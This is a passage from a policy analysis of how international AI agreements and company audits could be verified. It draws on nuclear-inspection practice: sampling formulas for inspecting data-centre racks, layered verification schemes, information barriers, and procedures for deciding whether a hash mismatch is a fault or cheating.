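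Agreeing on who checks the equipment is just as important. In an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, the inspecting team expected to test the equipment without explaining itself. The host team wanted an equal say, since a badly run test could make an honest country appear to be cheating. The inspectors refused, which made the hosts doubt their sincerity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

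By 2015 the British and Norwegian barrier could identify real weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory by checking whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium was above a threshold. The two countries still called it a research tool and were studying how often it would give a wrong result on an unknown object.

The closed facility in MIRI's plan for network taps is an information barrier for AI, because it examines confidential data and releases only an agreed answer. It also has an initialization problem. The facility can establish that a model follows the rules, but somebody still has to show that the company actually runs that model. Hashes help a great deal, since they can link the model in the facility to traffic that the taps recorded earlier, which has no equivalent for warheads. For the 46 servers, the auditor would also need evidence that the company runs its hacking tests in the room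 being inspected, and that the room isn't just maintained for visitors.

### How many racks to inspect

Inspectors at a large site can rarely examine everything, so they take a random sample. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, give the formula for choosing its size, which is consistent with the IAEA's practice:

> n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

- n is the number of items to inspect.
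- N is the total number of items.
- d is the number of altered items that the inspectors want to be able to detect.
- β is the chance they will accept of missing all the altered items, so the chance of detection is 1 − β.

If inspectors check a fraction n/N of the racks in a data centre, each altered rack has a 1 − n/N chance of escaping inspection. The chance that all d altered racks escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

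Suppose a data centre has 1,000 racks, and the inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one altered rack if the operator has altered 10. Then N is 1,000, d is 10 and β is 0.1:

> 0.1^(1/10) ≈ 0.794
>
> n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.794) ≈ 206

The inspectors have to open 206 racks. The answer depends heavily on how many racks a cheat would need to alter:

| Altered racks out of 1,000 | Racks to inspect for a 90 per cent chance of detection |
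|---|---|
| 1 | 900 |
| 10 | 206 |
| 100 | 23 |

The size of the site matters much less if the altered fraction stays the same. If 100 of 10,000 racks were altered, the inspectors would need to open 228, only 22 more than if 10 of 1,000 were altered.

Nuclear inspectors base d on how much material a bomb requires. *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a Los Alamos training guide (Geist, 2017), gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies that contain an average of 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235 each. The IAEA treats 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in this low-enriched form as a significant amount. To divert that much, a cheat would have to replace 15 assemblies with dummies, so d is 15. The IAEA wants a 50 per cent chance of detection for this material, which requires measuring five assemblies. It wants 90 per cent for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are closer to being usable in a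 weapon.

For a ban on large training runs, d would be the number of racks that a forbidden run needs, which might be hundreds. One altered machine is enough to break isolation, so in that case d is 1 and sampling saves almost no work. The auditor of the 46 servers would have to inspect 42 of them for a 90 per cent chance of finding the altered one, and inspecting all 46 would take little more effort.

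The formula assumes that inspectors choose racks at random and that the operator can't predict the choice or move altered racks out of the way. The list of racks must be complete, because a sample gives no information about racks in another building. The items must also be alike. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that this is usually not quite true of nuclear material, and it wouldn't be true of a data centre that mixed old and new chips. A cheating operator would use the most powerful racks and so need fewer of them.

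The formula is also an approximation, though a good one. In *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*, Krieger and Burr found that the exact calculation requires zero to three fewer inspections than the formula in all cases relevant to safeguards. In the example above, the exact calculation requires 205.

A more serious problem for AI hardware is the assumption that inspectors recognise an altered rack when they open it. If they notice each altered rack they open only half the time, independently, the 206 inspections give about a 66 per cent chance of detection, not 90. They would have to open about 411 racks to get back to 90 per cent. If they don't know what to look for, they could open all 1,000 and find nothing. Lu and colleagues account for this by including the instrument's chance of missing a defect. If that chance is too high, a larger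 sample can't compensate.

### Two plans for verifying AI agreements

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for rules on large AI projects, which they define as those using thousands of AI chips for several months. They drew on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses.

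| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The clearest view of what the chips are doing | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Sensors for power use and similar quantities | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers to analyse the readings |
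| Whistleblower programmes | Simple, familiar and ready to use | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Simple and familiar | Depends on whether accomplices can lie without being noticed |
| National intelligence | Familiar, and may not need the other side's cooperation | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

The plan depends heavily on how independent the layers are. If the six layers were fully independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, a violator would escape all of them less than 2 per cent of the time. But the taps and the sensors may both rely on the same trusted computers for analysis. An operator that corrupted those computers would defeat both layers, and its chance of escaping the other four would be about 6 per cent. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which is probably fair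 for whistleblowers and chips but less so for devices that share a building, guards and computers.

The personnel layers could be ready first, but their effectiveness is the hardest to estimate, particularly in a state that can punish whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues also worry that verification could expose secrets and concentrate power. They suggest limiting verification to large projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that uses the verification equipment.

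In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues assess which agreements states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. They deliberately choose hard assumptions, for example that companies can train large models across many small data centres and that treaties will cover secret military uses. They judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal. States can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could within five years. Whether they could by then verify agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies is rated "maybe". The researchers expect detailed rules on AI weapons to remain very difficult to verify, largely because armed forces won't want to reveal how the weapons work.

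Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce commitments to the data in a data centre, using either the chips' confidential computing features or new devices on the network. A neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured together would then check the data, much like the closed facility in MIRI's plan. Some leading chips already offer confidential computing, but the 2025 attacks on it show why Harack and colleagues also want both sides to inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously.

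Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months. They expect new features inside the chip to take several years and to face political and technical obstacles that have no obvious solution. The estimate of several months looks optimistic for anything that has to withstand a hostile state. Lucid Computing expects its test of two servers to take 18 months, and nobody has yet built the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues also say the cost and difficulty of installing the network devices on a large scale are unknown.

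Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They remained hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology, as when inspectors count chips in person instead of relying on remote location checks. States could start this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in. Harack and colleagues suggest making access easier by keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment, so that inspections don't expose it.

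### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

A treaty can ban a missile outright because it has one purpose, but an AI chip has many lawful uses and looks the same during all of them. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) lists this invisibility among the main obstacles to inspection. Nuclear material also has peaceful uses, and the IAEA copes partly by keeping accounts of how much each country has. Scher and Thiergart describe an equivalent for computing. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify what the chips were doing for 71 million of them, a forbidden project that needed 5 million can't have taken place there that month. This is a sensible way to check for large training runs, but it can't verify isolation, because sending a password out of a room takes almost no computing.

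Speed is a harder problem because someone hiding a prohibited program may need only seconds to delete it. Geist explains that the IAEA normally sets its inspection deadlines by how long a country would need to turn diverted material into a weapon. By that standard, even two hours' notice is too long for software, and the 108 hours in the Chemical Weapons Convention is far too long. Software verification therefore has to rely mostly on continuous records. Surprise visits would then mainly check that the recording instruments are intact and that nobody has added a cable to bypass them.

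Mittelsteadt quotes a test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, who considered verification effective if it detected a significant violation early enough to deny the other side the benefit. How early that is depends on the violation. A secret training run that lasts four months gives inspectors several chances to detect it. Model weights might be stolen within an hour, and discovering the theft the next day would not undo it.

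Weapons work tends to leave physical traces. IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran during visits in 2019 and 2020. A computation may not leave any comparable trace once somebody has wiped the memory and disks. Evidence of it may exist only if the parties arranged beforehand to record it, through taps, meters or commitments. An inspector who arrives at an unmonitored data centre after a tip-off may therefore find servers doing ordinary work and learn very little about what they ran the previous month.

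In other respects AI is easier to verify than weapons. Only a few factories make the leading chips. Unlike the dismantling of a warhead, a computation can be repeated, sometimes exactly, and auditors can recheck old records with newer software.

Political comparisons are less encouraging. Harack and colleagues note that states took decades to work out verification well enough to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the major powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments that expect AI to determine which countries are most powerful are unlikely to dismiss that threat, and they may not have decades to negotiate. A company and its auditor can reach agreement much more easily because neither is a military threat to the other.

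### Deciding whether an anomaly is a fault or cheating

False alarms are very likely in a large inspection, even if the operator is honest. Suppose the inspectors who open 206 racks use a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones. They should expect about two false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 87 per cent. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence of cheating. A second test with the same error rate but independent errors would wrongly confirm only about one false alarm in 100. The two tests have to differ enough that a single mistake, such as an error in a shared reference photograph, would not mislead both.

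When a hash doesn't match, the cause might be an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory, or a bug in the auditor's own software. MIRI calls the difficulty of telling these causes apart the attribution problem. If the parties excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, they won't deter cheating, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. MIRI cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

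Its remedy is to test the system beforehand, so that everyone knows which faults are normal, and to agree on a procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear. MIRI has not worked out the stages and asks for advice from people with experience of weapons inspections. For the 46 servers, a procedure might look like this:

1. Both sides copy the records at once, and nobody restarts or repairs the machine.
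2. The auditor repeats the check with different equipment.
3. The company has two days to explain the result, using records that it committed to before the anomaly.
4. If the explanation doesn't fit, the auditor opens the server, questions the technicians separately and examines the underlying data under agreed confidentiality rules.
5. By a fixed date, the auditor reports a fault, a breach or an unresolved anomaly. Unresolved means unverified for the whole period affected.

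The auditor should also keep count of the faults. If testing produced about three mismatches a month and April has 17, there may be a problem even if the company has a convincing excuse for each one. The pattern can be informative too, because faults caused by cosmic rays should not cluster on the nights when a particular engineer is on duty.

Sometimes the host refuses to cooperate with the next stage. Nuclear inspectors can draw an adverse inference from the refusal, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI audits. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could also make refusal a violation in itself. That is fair only if the agreement clearly defines what the auditor may ask for.

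The fixed date matters because an investigation can otherwise continue indefinitely. After finding the uranium particles in Iran, the IAEA held repeated high-level meetings and was still seeking explanations years later. Without a deadline, a company could similarly keep its "isolated" label for years by repeatedly promising another report.
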